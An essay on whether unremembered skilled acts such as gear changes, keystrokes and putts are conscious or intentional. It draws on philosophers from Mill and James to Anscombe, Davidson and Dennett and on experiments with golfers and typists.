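In 1865 Mill attacked the idea of unconscious mental states in *Sir William Hamilton's Doctrine of Unconscious Mental Modifications*, a chapter of his *Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. On unused knowledge, he said that a man sitting in a chair has the power to walk across the room, but we would hardly call this power a latent act of walking. By the same reasoning, the Comtesse had kept an ability to speak Breton that she couldn't use while awake, but she need not have had any Breton thoughts for twenty years. Against the argument from small perceptions, Mill replied that a cause may have no effect until there is enough of it, which is James's point about the balance.

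Mill agreed with Stewart about some kinds of forgetting. In the previous chapter of the *Examination*, he observed that a reader who closes a book can't recall how the individual letters looked. He thought the reader must have had a momentary sensation of each letter, or he would not have understood the meaning. This argument has the same weakness as Stewart's example of the accountant.

Mill suspected, however, that the missing links in a train of thought had never occurred. He described a soldier who is wounded in battle but is too excited to notice. If the wound had hurt as much as usual, Mill reasoned, the soldier would surely have attended to the pain and remembered it. Mill thought it more probable that the wound affected the local nerves in the normal way, but the nervous centres were too occupied for any sensation to arise. Similarly, one state of the nerves might follow another so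 quickly that the thoughts that usually accompany them never occur. Mill would accept Hamilton's unconscious modifications only as modifications of the nerves.

The soldier's failure to remember pain is good evidence that he felt none, because a wound ordinarily hurts a great deal. Nobody would expect to remember willing a single finger movement, so the same reasoning doesn't count against Stewart.

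The physiologist William Carpenter had already named this kind of mental work "unconscious cerebration". In *Principles of Mental Physiology* (1874), he held that the cerebrum can act by reflex, as the spinal cord does, and that we become conscious of what it has done only when the results reach a lower part of the brain, which he called the sensorium. For instance, people give up trying to remember a name, and it comes to them an hour later while they are busy with something else. Carpenter thought the cerebrum had carried on the search. He also gave the example of Mill himself, whom he had often seen threading his way through the afternoon crowds in Cheapside without bumping into anyone. Mill told him that he was working out his *System of Logic* on these walks, and that he didn't recognise even close friends until they greeted him.

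Carpenter remarked that people could accept his facts without his physiology, since Hamilton and Mill agreed about the facts. The physiology is attractive because nobody doubts that brain activity exists. But it doesn't establish whether the automatic or the unconscious explanation is right, because Carpenter's observations in Cheapside don't show whether Mill unconsciously intended to pass between two pedestrians or only made a practised swerve.

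### The diner who forgot his dinner

By 1890 James had collected ten supposed proofs of unconscious mental states, including the one from habit. He allowed two explanations for a train of thought like Hamilton's. Either the middle idea was conscious and the person forgot it at once, as Stewart believed, or the idea never occurred and its "brain-tract" alone linked the ideas on either side of it, as Mill believed. James rejected the view that the middle idea occurred unconsciously.

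James claims that habits must involve consciousness because the cerebral hemispheres take part in them. But the brain-tract that joins two thoughts is presumably in the hemispheres too. If it can work without consciousness, so can the tracts that move a practised hand, and Carpenter would have said that they do.

James was most confident about sleepwalking and epilepsy, where he thought very rapid forgetting was "certainly the explanation" for the missing memory. Some patients eat dinner in a restaurant and pay for it during an attack, then know nothing about it when they come to. James argued by analogy with hypnosis. A hypnotised person normally wakes with no memory of the trance, but may remember everything if the hypnotist tells him during the trance that he will. A suggestion that restores an accurate memory can't have created the original event, so this is good evidence that hypnotised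 people take in what happens to them, but much weaker evidence about epilepsy.

In 1992 Palmini, Gloor and Jones-Gotman provided more direct evidence when they described patients with "pure amnestic seizures", who could talk and behave normally during some of their attacks but had no memory of them afterwards. James's explanation fits these patients well, because they showed at the time that they could use what they saw and heard. In many other seizures, the patient fumbles with buttons or wanders about without responding to questions, and may have no conscious experience to forget.

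James gave a friend's voice as an example of a process without ideas. An overtone in the voice may help you to recognise him, though you can't pick it out even while he is speaking. You can listen for it as long as you like, so forgetting can't explain the failure. On James's account, the overtone affects the brain and so brings your friend's name to mind, without ever producing an idea of its own.

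James's last case is a man who realises that he has been in love for several weeks. James argued that the man had consciously felt the love all along and has only now given it a name, and that a feeling and a later thought about it are two separate mental states. Some people who deny having intended something may likewise have been aware of the intention without thinking of it as one.

These replies show that nobody has to believe in unconscious ideas, but they don't show that there are none. To rule them out, James relied on the premise that a mental state is nothing more than how it feels while it lasts. Anyone who defines an intention by what it represents and guides can reject that premise.

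Scholars still dispute what James's view commits him to. The philosopher Eric Thomas Weber argues that Freud, in *The Unconscious* (1915), repeated many of the arguments that James had refuted twenty-five years before and never mentioned the refutations. Weber therefore opposes counting James as a supporter of the Freudian unconscious. His position is compatible with the claim in *William James and the Unconscious* that James accepted much of what psychologists now call unconscious processing, because a brain process need not involve anything like a Freudian wish. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James described the discovery of memories and thoughts outside a person's ordinary consciousness as the most important advance in psychology since his student days. But he added that they must be "conscious facts of some sort", which is the divided explanation, so his enthusiasm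 doesn't settle the dispute in Freud's favour.

### Orwell and Stalin

Stewart, Hamilton and James all assumed that an unremembered event had either been conscious or not. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that over very short intervals there may be no fact about whether the event was conscious.

One of Dennett's examples is an experiment in which a disc flashes on a screen, followed almost immediately by a ring that fits around the place where the disc was. People say they saw only the ring. He describes two possible explanations. In the "Orwellian" one, the person consciously saw the disc, but the ring erased her memory of it before she could speak, much as the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrites old newspapers. In the "Stalinesque" one, her brain removed the disc before she became conscious of it, much as the evidence in a show trial is fixed in advance.

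Dennett argues that, on both explanations, the disc affected her visual system, the ring interfered, and she sincerely reports only a ring. Both predict the same answers and button presses. Even a complete record of her brain activity wouldn't decide between them, because they differ only on which point in that record marks the start of consciousness. In his view there is no such point, because the brain has no single place where everything comes together for the person to experience it, which he calls the Cartesian Theater. The brain settles colour, shape and position in different regions at different times, and a person's answer to a question may draw on the results at any stage. He concludes that "she saw it and forgot" and "she never saw it" are two descriptions of the same events.

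Stewart's volitions, at one every 30 milliseconds, are well within the range that Dennett has in mind. The case of the patient in the restaurant is outside it, because Dennett accepts that over longer periods we can distinguish a person who experienced something and forgot it from one who never experienced it. The first could have talked about the experience and acted on it before forgetting.

Even for short intervals, a critic can accept that consciousness has no sharp beginning and still think that it occurs, just as it is dark at midnight although nightfall has no sharp beginning. If an experience takes a few tenths of a second to build up, some events will be borderline, but others will be well past the border before the person forgets them. The lack of a sharp beginning therefore casts doubt only on exactly when she became conscious of the disc. To cast doubt on whether she was ever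 conscious of it, Dennett needs a further principle, which he calls "first-person operationalism". It says that nobody can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that she is, a claim close to the one Stewart denied.

Pain makes the principle hard to accept. A stab of pain that lasts a fifth of a second and leaves no memory still seems bad for the person while it lasts, and it would be strange if whether she suffered depended on how we chose to describe her brain. Dennett thinks that once we know whether she winced, whether her heart raced and whether she would have tried to stop the pain, there is nothing left to find out. Many philosophers feel that he has left out the pain itself. Their intuition is strong, though it comes from pains that people did notice. It is weaker for volitions, because few people have a clear idea of what it is like to will a thumb onto a key, and so they have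 less reason to insist that the feeling must have been either present or absent.

### Looking for a lost experience

Anyone who rejects Dennett's argument still needs a way to find out whether a particular act was conscious. The obvious method is Locke's, which is to ask the person immediately. In 1957 William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman reported doing this with sleepers. People woken during rapid eye movements described a dream 152 times out of 191, compared with only 11 times out of 160 when woken at other times. Most people remember far fewer dreams than this in the morning, so they apparently forget dreams every night, which Locke found very hard to conceive.

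Dennett once suggested that the brain might compose a dream unconsciously and insert it into memory before waking. Dement and Kleitman's results make this less likely but don't rule it out. They also asked sleepers whether they had been dreaming for five minutes or fifteen. The sleepers were right about five times in six, but composing a dream unconsciously could take time too.

Asking people about an act immediately may also change what the question is meant to measure. In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues showed people a very faint striped patch, then drew their attention to its location after it had disappeared. Even when this cue came up to 400 milliseconds late, it made people more likely to say they had seen the patch and better at judging the angle of its stripes. The experiment resembles Leibniz's example of the noise. The late cue either rescued an experience that people were about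 to forget or made something conscious for the first time. The question "Did you will that?" could have either effect on a performer who answers "yes".

Later recall with a cue has the advantage that the question can't affect the original event. If a hint brings back details that the person couldn't have guessed, she must have stored them. But people can store things they were never conscious of. Hamilton repeats a story from Coleridge about a young German woman, unable to read, who talked in Latin, Greek and Hebrew during a fever. A physician traced many of the passages to the books of a pastor she had lived with as a girl, who used to read aloud while walking up and down by the kitchen door. If the story is true, her brain had stored those sounds in detail, but we still don't know whether she was listening at the time or thinking only about something else. A failure to recall is also inconclusive,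 because a better hint might have succeeded.

Other tests look for effects on what people do next. All sides agree that unremembered events can have such effects, so psychologists have looked for ones that require awareness. In 1994 Debner and Jacoby flashed a word, then showed people its first few letters and asked them to complete these with any word *except* the one they had just seen. When the flash was long enough, people managed to avoid the word. When it was very short, they used the word more often than people who hadn't been shown it. The word had evidently influenced them, but they couldn't exclude it as instructed. This suggests that they weren't conscious of it, but someone who saw the word and immediately forgot it would make the same mistake. The test shows that the word wasn't available for control when they needed it, which is a matter of access consciousness, but leaves open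 whether they experienced it briefly.

Brain recordings avoid the delay. A large wave, the P3b, typically appears from about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that people report and is missing after one that they don't. In 2012 Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard found that people could notice a square on a screen without producing the wave, which appeared only when the square mattered for their task. The P3b, which had looked like a possible sign of consciousness, may therefore have more to do with using or reporting what one sees than with seeing it. A similar question arises about patients who respond under anaesthesia and remember nothing, and about people who may see unattended objects and instantly forget them.

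The philosopher Ned Block thinks better measures could overcome this problem. If clear cases of conscious vision always involve a certain kind of activity in the visual areas, and a person shows that activity, it may be most reasonable to conclude that she had the experience, whatever she says. Scientists often accept things they can't observe directly because doing so makes better sense of the rest of the evidence. Dennett can answer that this measure itself relies on reports, since the clear cases are clear only because people report them. The activity may therefore be a sign of something that makes reports possible.

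Block's method would be even harder to apply to a harpsichord player. Researchers can show someone a bright square for two seconds and be confident that she sees it. To find the brain activity that goes with conscious willing, they would first need finger movements that the player had definitely willed one by one, and the best candidates are the ones she makes when playing slowly.

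## Does acting intentionally require knowing what one is doing?

Some philosophers would say that doing something intentionally includes knowing that one is doing it. On this view, there is no need to search the harpsichord player's brain for intentions she doesn't know about, because she couldn't have any. Similarly, if the driver didn't know that she was changing gear, she didn't do it intentionally, whatever was happening in her brain. The unconscious explanation would then be false of intentions by definition. No experiment can overturn a definition, so we should check whether this one is right before turning to the experiments.

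### Knowing without looking

The view that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, roughly the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If someone asks a man why he is sawing, the question applies if he answers "To make a shelf" or even "No particular reason", but not if he answers "I didn't know I was doing that".

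The same act can have many descriptions. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* quotes Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. He is doing one thing, and he does it intentionally only under the descriptions he knows.

Anscombe thought that a man who is sawing knows without observation what he is doing. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, she took the idea from Wittgenstein, who applied it to our knowledge of how our limbs are arranged, and she extended it to our intentions. Knowing about a movement in this way doesn't make it intentional, since people also know without looking when a leg jerks as they fall asleep. The sawing differs from the jerk because the man can also say, without observation, why he is doing it.

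Anscombe compared our knowledge of our own actions to a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. Suppose both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that the detective should correct his list, but the shopper should change what is in the basket. Our knowledge of our own actions is like the shopper's list because it guides what we do. An intention as we have defined it also guides what we do, but Anscombe also requires that the shopper be able to say what is on his list.

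Anscombe rejected Stewart's volitions. She denied that calling an action intentional attributes an extra feature to it, and she thought it a mistake to look for the real intention in some inner event that starts the movement. The only willing she could make sense of was the kind in which you stare at an object and will it to move. So she would have asked only whether the player knew what she was doing, not whether an act of will came before each movement of the player's thumb.

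Her claim is also weaker than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) stresses that the knowledge need not involve a conscious belief. A woman who unlocks her front door while composing an email in her head may not be thinking about the door. But if she would immediately answer "Unlocking the door" if asked what she was doing, there is a good case that she knew.

### Ten carbon copies

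Donald Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. His example is a man trying to make ten copies at once by pressing hard as he writes on a stack of paper, with carbon paper between the sheets to transfer the writing. The man can't see the bottom sheets, and he doubts that the writing is reaching them. If it is, Davidson argued, then he is making ten copies intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to.

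Davidson's second example is a man who writes his will to provide for his children. He may die unsure whether he has provided for them, but if the will works, he provided for them intentionally. The carbon-copy example is better, because the tenth sheet already shows whether the man making the copies succeeded.

One reply is that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and knows that he is trying. Davidson thought this sounded wrong, since we would naturally say that he is trying to make copies and intends to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better objection. If he intended only to try, he did everything he intended even if nine of the sheets are blank, a conclusion he would hardly accept.

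Another reply is that belief comes in degrees. Kieran Setiya describes someone recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back while his hand is anaesthetised. He may clench it intentionally without believing that he has. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he is doing the thing than he would otherwise be, which is plausible for both the fist and the copies. Even this modest requirement implies that if the driver has no idea that she is changing gear, she has no intention to change gear, because she isn't even slightly confident that she is doing it.

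A third reply points out that people can be doing things they never finish. A man hit by a car as he steps off the kerb was crossing the road. Similarly, the man with the carbon paper may know that he is making ten copies even if the writing isn't going through the first time and he will have to go over it again. This is a fair point about the word "making", but it preserves the man's knowledge by weakening what he is said to know. Anscombe herself warned against the "false avenue of escape" of saying that, in the intentional sense, I really do whatever I think I am doing. And if someone means to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turning, it is odd to say that he knows he is walking home by the shortest route.

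I think Davidson is right that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. But his example doesn't support unconscious intentions, because the man knows what he intends and is unsure only about what is on the paper. The driver seems to be unaware of something about herself. A real parallel to her would be a man who was surprised to learn that he had been trying to make copies at all.

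Some accounts of how we know our actions would allow someone to act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. Sarah Paul argues in *How We Know What We're Doing* that intentions are not beliefs, and that we know what we are doing by inferring it from our intentions. If so, an intention that the driver had no access to could still move her hand, but she could not infer from it what she was doing. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book, also concludes that acting intentionally doesn't strictly require knowing what one is doing.

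### Known under what description?

Davidson kept a weaker version of the requirement. He thought that an agent must know what he is doing under *some* description, as the man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing. He applied this to skilled movements too. He couldn't have described how his fingers moved when he tied his shoelaces, but he knew that he was moving his body in just the way required to tie them. He admitted that such descriptions are "apt to be trivial and unrevealing", and said that this guarantees that there will always be one.

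On this view, the harpsichord player knows that she is moving her fingers in the way the sonata requires, and the driver knows that she is doing whatever it takes with her hands and feet to get home. But then almost anyone acting on purpose meets this requirement, including the driver, even if she is completely unaware of the gear change.

She may not pass it that easily, though. Sawing Smith's plank is the same event as sawing the plank, so the man who knows about one knows about the other under a different description. But a gear change is only a small part of the drive home, and someone can know about a whole without knowing about each part.

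Hunter (2015) argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson was closer to Anscombe than most readers suppose, because he required two beliefs for every intentional action. Someone who intentionally turns on a light believes in general that turning it on will illuminate the room, and this belief helps to cause the action. She also believes of this particular action that it will illuminate the room. This belief makes up her awareness of the action and doesn't cause it. Hunter concedes that Davidson mentioned the second belief only in passing.

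The driver knows that changing down helps on a hill, but she may not have a belief about this gear change. Believing that her hands and feet are doing whatever is necessary doesn't count as one, because she believes that equally between gear changes, when her hand is on the wheel. If general beliefs like these are enough, she meets the requirement without being aware of changing gear, which makes it too weak to be interesting. But if the requirement is a belief about this gear change, we don't know whether she meets it.

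### The tongue and the office door

Brian O'Shaughnessy thought some acts fail even the weak requirement. In *The Will* (1980) he pointed out that you may suddenly notice that your tongue has been moving. You had no purpose in moving it, and until that moment you didn't know it was moving. But unlike an eyelid twitch, the movement is one you can simply stop once you notice it. He called such acts *sub-intentional*. On his view, you were exercising your will, but you had no intention, and the movement was not intentional under any description.

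If unnoticed tongue movements are actions but not intentional ones, Davidson was wrong to think that every action is intentional under some description. Anscombe's claim is safe, because it concerns only intentional actions, and people say of their tongue movements, "I didn't know I was doing that." But these movements may not be actions. The fact that people can easily stop them shows only that they can take control of their tongues, as they can of their breathing.

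O'Shaughnessy holds that there was a willing, of which you were unaware, but no intention, so his view also doesn't fit neatly under either the automatic or the unconscious explanation. It makes more sense given his broader theory. As Antonia Peacocke explains in *Mental Action*, he and Lucy O'Brien held that action is itself psychological and needs no separate mental state to guide it.

Most of the acts in dispute serve a purpose. *Doxastic Agent's Awareness* gives two examples of acting without awareness: absent-mindedly tapping a foot and unlocking one's front door on automatic pilot. The foot-tapping achieves nothing in particular, but unlocking the door gets the person inside, and if the key sticks she will probably jiggle it.

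Alfred Mele uses a similar example in *Effective Intentions* (2009). He unlocked his office door intentionally one morning, and he intended to unlock it. But he always unlocks it in the morning, so he didn't need to decide to. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have stopped to think and then decided to go in. As it was, he acquired the intention without doing anything to form it. Mele thinks that an intention's function is to start an action, sustain it and guide it to its end, and that none of this requires the agent to be conscious of the intention. So if habitual actions are intentional, we should expect many of the intentions behind them never to become conscious.

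Mele's account of how he acquired the intention is convincing, and Davidson had similarly said that a person may acquire an intention slowly or without noticing, and so be unable to say when it happened. But one way to resist the conclusion that the intention was unconscious in any sense that matters here is Anscombe's. If a colleague had asked Mele what he was doing, he would have said "Unlocking my door", so he knew, even if he wasn't thinking about it. On this reply, Mele's intention wasn't conscious but was easy to report, so his example doesn't help us with the driver, who may have had no answer.

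The second is to deny that he had any intention specifically to unlock the door. On this view, he intended to get to work, and the sight of the door set off a movement he had practised for years. Michael Bratman, who thinks of intentions mainly as plans, allows that people can do something intentionally without intending specifically to do it. This is the automatic explanation again, and Mele's description of the morning doesn't rule it out. Mele's assumption that an intentional action must have an intention behind it is natural, but it isn't evidence that there was one in this case.

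Behaviour that a stored response couldn't easily produce, such as the driver's avoiding second gear after the mechanic's warning, would be better evidence of a guiding representation. Experiments on skilled typing test for this kind of guidance. Hypnotised people who carry out complex instructions while denying that they mean to are an even harder case for Anscombe. She can say that they don't act intentionally, but that only withholds the word "intentional" from acts that a representation guided, and we would need another word for the representation.

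### Judging and deciding

Many of the acts that interested Stewart involve no movement. His untaught algebraist thought for a little before saying "eight", and did any working in his head.

Christopher Peacocke (2023) argues in *Mental Action and Self-Awareness* that we have action-awareness of our mental actions as well as our bodily ones. The driver knows without looking that she is reaching for the lever. In Peacocke's view, someone who judges that it will rain, or decides to take an umbrella, is aware of judging or deciding in a similar way, without observing a decision in her mind and inferring that it is hers. This fits ordinary experience quite well, since adding up a bill in your head feels like something you are doing, much as adding it up on paper does.

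If Peacocke is right, people are aware of what they are doing while they do it, and don't have to look inwards afterwards to find out. But this awareness is not necessarily accurate. People with phantom limbs can seem to themselves to be moving an arm they no longer have, and someone might similarly seem to herself to be making a judgement that she is not making.

Galen Strawson thinks mistakes of this kind are normal. Upton and Brent (2018) explain in *Meditation and the scope of mental action* that he limits mental action to "the fostering of conditions hospitable to contents' coming to mind". On his view, you can set your mind to a problem and bring it back when it strays, but then you wait, perhaps for only a fraction of a second, until a thought arrives. He compares this to jumping off a wall, where you jump but don't then perform an act of falling.

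Strawson's view offers a simple account of this case. On this view, the algebraist asked himself the question, and the answer, eight, came to him. He had no forgotten acts of reasoning to report because he performed none after asking the question.

Strawson's view also avoids a puzzle about intending to think. If you could think that the sun is shining only by first intending to think exactly that, the thought would already be in your mind before you thought it. But other views can avoid this puzzle too. Antonia Peacocke gives the example of someone who needs an adjective for a word game. He intends to think of an adjective, gets a few nouns, rejects them, and arrives at "squishy". He didn't intend to think of "squishy" in particular, but he did intentionally think of an adjective, and he controlled the search by rejecting the nouns. Similarly, a darts player intends to hit the treble twenty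 without intending to hit a particular spot within it.

Upton and Brent object to the wall example as well. On Anscombe's view, if I jump because I want to land on the grass, getting to the ground is part of what I do intentionally, even though I get there mostly by gravity. They also point to meditation. Someone who attends to her breath has to keep her attention there, notice when it wanders and bring it back, which doesn't look much like triggering a thought and waiting. They admit that Strawson might describe this as a series of small triggerings. But the more often she has to correct her attention, the more she resembles Stewart's balancer rather than someone falling off a wall.

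*Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency* points out that we can't judge something just because it would pay us to. If I offered you a thousand pounds to judge that Paris is in Spain, you could say it or imagine it, but you couldn't judge it. An intermediate position is that judging may still be an action in the way that breaking a window with a stone is. You throw the stone, or look for evidence, and the rest follows. I find this position more plausible than Strawson's view for judgements and less plausible for decisions, since people can settle arbitrarily between two equally good restaurants.

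Strawson relies partly on introspection. He thinks that when we attend to our own thinking, we find thoughts arriving, though we are prone to experience their arrival as something we do. If he is right, our sense of what we are doing is unreliable exactly where Peacocke relies on it. *Mental actions*, an essay on the Brains blog, describes the opposite mistake. It argues that mind-wandering feels passive but is active, because unconscious decisions about where to direct attention make the mind change subject. The two accounts can't both be right about every case, and the feeling of acting, or its absence, can't settle the disagreement.

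### Who wills the willing?

Gilbert Ryle thought that philosophers had invented volitions, and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he argued that they lead to an infinite regress. Philosophers introduced volitions to explain what makes an action voluntary. On this view, a player's thumb moves voluntarily because she willed it. If the willing is not itself voluntary, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. If it is, then by the same theory she must have willed to will it, and so on without end.

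Davidson used a similar argument against the idea that an agent causes his simplest actions by some prior event. If the prior event is itself an action, then the action it causes isn't one of the simplest. If it isn't an action, the theory explains acting by something more obscure.

Ryle also mocked volitions by asking how many a believer in them performs when he recites "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. He remarked that believers find this hard to answer, although on their own theory they shouldn't. The question would not have embarrassed Stewart. His theory says that we forget our volitions almost at once, so he should expect not to know how many he had performed. But nothing of his that we have seen so far answers the regress.

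A defender of volitions could stop Ryle's regress by saying that volitions are the one kind of act that needs no further act to make it voluntary. Hugh McCann defended a view of this kind in 1974, with volition as the basic mental action that makes all others possible. But if one kind of act can be voluntary without a volition behind it, Ryle can ask why moving a thumb couldn't be too.

Joëlle Proust's *A Plea for Mental Acts* (2001) gives a different answer. It distinguishes mental *operations*, such as remembering, from mental *acts*. The smell of floor polish may bring back your old school without your doing anything. When you try to recall an actor's name and dismiss the wrong names as they come up, your memory performs the same sort of operation, but you steer it towards a result. The steering makes it an act, just as steering distinguishes raising your arm from your arm's going up.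 This avoids the regress because steering an operation isn't a separate, earlier act that would itself need steering.

I think this is a good but incomplete answer to Ryle. Antonia Peacocke doubts that causes alone can explain the difference between acts and happenings. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The thought caused what it represented, but he did not let go intentionally. Proust can reply that the thought didn't steer his hands, but she then needs an account of steering that excludes thermostats.

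Her answer also supports Stewart only in part. It shows that mental acts are possible, but it replaces the separate volition before each finger movement with control during the movement. Since control can operate without anyone being aware of it, her answer leaves open whether the player knew what her thumb was doing.

### Known at the time and then lost

Anscombe's claim concerns whether an agent knows what he is doing while he does it, and doesn't imply that he will remember it afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of her followers go further and limit this special kind of knowledge to actions in progress. Other readers think she meant to include what one has done. Even if she did, people can forget what they once knew. A man who dictates a letter under the influence of a drug and remembers nothing the next day could have known at every moment what he was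 dictating.

If the driver knew about each gear change and then forgot it, Anscombe's claim would still hold, as would Peacocke's view that awareness accompanies the act. The driver would also meet Davidson's requirement that she know the act under some description. Stewart's view of practised performers would be correct about her awareness, but she might have known that she was changing gear without performing a separate act of will. Proust's account would be unaffected, because Proust defines mental acts by how they are controlled, and Strawson's would be compatible with any amount of forgetting.

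Claims that an agent never knew of an act would lose support if the agent was briefly aware of it and then forgot. If you were aware of moving your tongue but forgot within a second, O'Shaughnessy's example isn't a case of acting unawares. Mele's door example has the same problem. It requires an intention that never becomes conscious, but a man who can't recall an intention an hour later may have had a conscious one and forgotten it.

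These philosophers would divide differently over an act that the agent *never* knew of. Anscombe would have to say that it wasn't intentional. Peacocke would have to say either that it wasn't an action of the relevant kind or that awareness doesn't always accompany such actions. The act would give O'Shaughnessy and Mele the example their views need.

On Anscombe's definition of intention, therefore, the driver's inability to describe her gear changes once she is home doesn't show that they were unintentional. To show that, one would need to know what she could have said while changing gear.

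## How much do skilled people know of what their hands do?

Psychologists have mostly studied golfers and typists, because it is hard to stop a commuter in the middle of a gear change. They can record exactly what a typist's hands did and compare the record with what she says they did, which nobody could do for the harpsichord player.

### The last putt

In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had novices and experienced golfers putt on an artificial green. They reasoned, as Carr explains in *Choking under pressure*, that if a practised putt doesn't need attention, the golfer should remember little about it. They asked the golfers to write down the steps of a typical putt and, after at least 70 putts, to describe the last one in enough detail for a friend to repeat it.

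Experienced golfers listed more steps than novices when describing a typical putt, but fewer when recalling the last putt they had taken. Beilock and Carr called this *expertise-induced amnesia*. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, by Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, reports that novices described about two more steps about mechanics, such as the position of the hands on the club.

Beilock and Carr gave some experienced golfers an S-shaped putter with odd weights, which upset their normal stroke. Those golfers wrote long accounts of their last putt, which makes it less likely that experienced golfers with normal putters wrote short accounts just because they left out what they thought any friend would know. In later experiments, the same laboratory played words to golfers while they putted. With a normal putter, experienced golfers were as accurate as they were without the words, and they later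 recognised more of the words than novices did. With the strange putter, both their accuracy and their memory for the words got worse. Experts apparently need little attention for a normal stroke but a good deal for an unfamiliar one.

These results fit the automatic explanation. On that view, a golfer decides to send the ball towards the hole at a certain pace and makes no separate decision about his wrists. With the strange putter he has to start making such decisions, and he remembers them. The unconscious explanation predicts the same answers, as it usually does. Forgetting also explains the results about as well. Stewart, who tied memory to attention, would have expected memory to return when attention did. The golfers wrote their answers after the putt, and Beilock and Carr didn't vary the delay, so a golfer who knew what his wrists were doing during the stroke might have forgotten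 before he wrote his answer. The experiments make it unlikely that an expert's stroke involves volitions that take much attention, but they don't rule out the kind Stewart believed in, which take hardly any.

### The missing keys

Skilled typists seem unable to say where many of the keys are, though one would expect them to use that knowledge several times a second. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) gave a hundred typists a picture of a blank keyboard and eighty seconds to fill in the letters. The typists averaged about 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but on average they put only about 15 of the 26 letters in the right place. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, the typists did better but were still wrong about a fifth of the time.

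In Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), Kristy Snyder concludes that people can do extremely complicated things "without knowing explicitly what we are doing". Her conclusion goes further than her experiments. The typists were unsure where *t* is on the keyboard, but they presumably knew that they were typing a certain sentence, and they may have known that they were typing a *t*. A typist could consciously will every letter and still be unable to draw the keyboard. So the result excludes only volitions that specify a key's position, such as a decision to press the fifth key in the top row. It leaves all four explanations open for the decision to type a *t*.

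The last experiment in the series bears more directly on the eighteenth-century dispute, because Hartley and Stewart both assumed that a beginner deliberately directs each finger. The researchers had people practise on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Vanderbilt University reports that once they were reasonably proficient, they could place 17 letters on average, about as many as on the familiar layout. If practice gradually destroyed an explicit map of the keys, people who had just learned a layout should have known it much better than that, so they seem never to have had a complete map.

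The researchers suggest that people now pick up typing by trial and error when they are very young. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, recalled that typing classes in his boyhood began with memorising the keyboard. His generation may have gone through something closer to the stages Hartley described.

### One word, several keystrokes

If a typist doesn't decide on each keystroke, something else must put the letters in order. Hartley would have said that each movement triggers the next. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that the feeling of one movement can't trigger the next, because there isn't time. A musician's fingers can make up to sixteen strokes a second in an order that keeps changing, which leaves about 60 milliseconds for each. People generally need at least 100 milliseconds to feel one movement and respond with another, so the next stroke must be under way before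 the musician has felt the last one.

After *t*, a typist needs *h* in "the", *o* in "to" and *r* in "try", so the next movement depends on the word as well as on the previous movement. This is a problem for the idea that movements form a chain, even if each command triggers the next directly, without waiting for any sensation. Lashley also pointed to mistakes in fast typing, such as "lokk" for "look". The typist has doubled a letter, as the word requires, but it is the wrong one. It is hard to see how a chain of single letters would lead to this. It makes sense if she had a plan for the whole word that included an instruction to double a letter, and the instruction became attached to the wrong one.

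Logan and Matthew Crump turned this idea into a theory of typing with two *loops*, each of which is a process that acts, checks the result and adjusts. Suppose a typist is copying a sentence with the word "them" in it:

1. In the outer loop, she reads the word and forms an intention to type it.
2. The outer loop passes the whole word to the inner loop.
3. The inner loop turns the word into four letters and prepares all four keystrokes together, so that a finger can start towards *m* while another is still pressing *e*.
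4. The inner loop releases the keystrokes in order, and uses the feel of the fingers and keys to check them.
5. The outer loop checks the word on the screen and moves on to the next.

The typist has one intention for the word, and a lower process controls the keystrokes. Psychologists call this arrangement *hierarchical control*.

One test of the theory is to ask typists to control something that only the inner loop handles. In 2009 Logan and Crump told typists to type only the letters in a word that they would normally type with one hand. The typists slowed down markedly and made more mistakes. They had no such trouble when the letters to type were marked in colour, so the disruption didn't come from leaving letters out. They apparently couldn't readily tell which hand types which letter.

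In 2010 Logan and Crump more directly compared what typists do with what they say. People typed single words on a computer that sometimes corrected a mistake on the screen before they could see it, and sometimes inserted a mistake into a word they had typed correctly. When the experimenters asked whether they had typed the word correctly, they usually went by the screen, taking credit for the computer's corrections and blame for the mistakes it inserted.

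The typists' hands showed a different pattern. People normally slow down just after hitting a wrong key, and these typists did so after their own mistakes, even when the computer had corrected them, but not after mistakes the computer had inserted. In a further experiment, Logan and Crump told the typists about the tampering and allowed them to say the computer was responsible. The typists became better at disowning the inserted mistakes, but they still often took credit for words the computer had corrected.

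The forgetting explanation fits this evidence poorly. A typist who was conscious of hitting the wrong key would have to forget it before answering a question about that very word, and mainly when the screen showed the word typed correctly. On Dennett's Orwellian account, seeing the correct word might erase her brief awareness of the slip. But it is simpler to suppose that she judged her typing by the screen because she had no better evidence.

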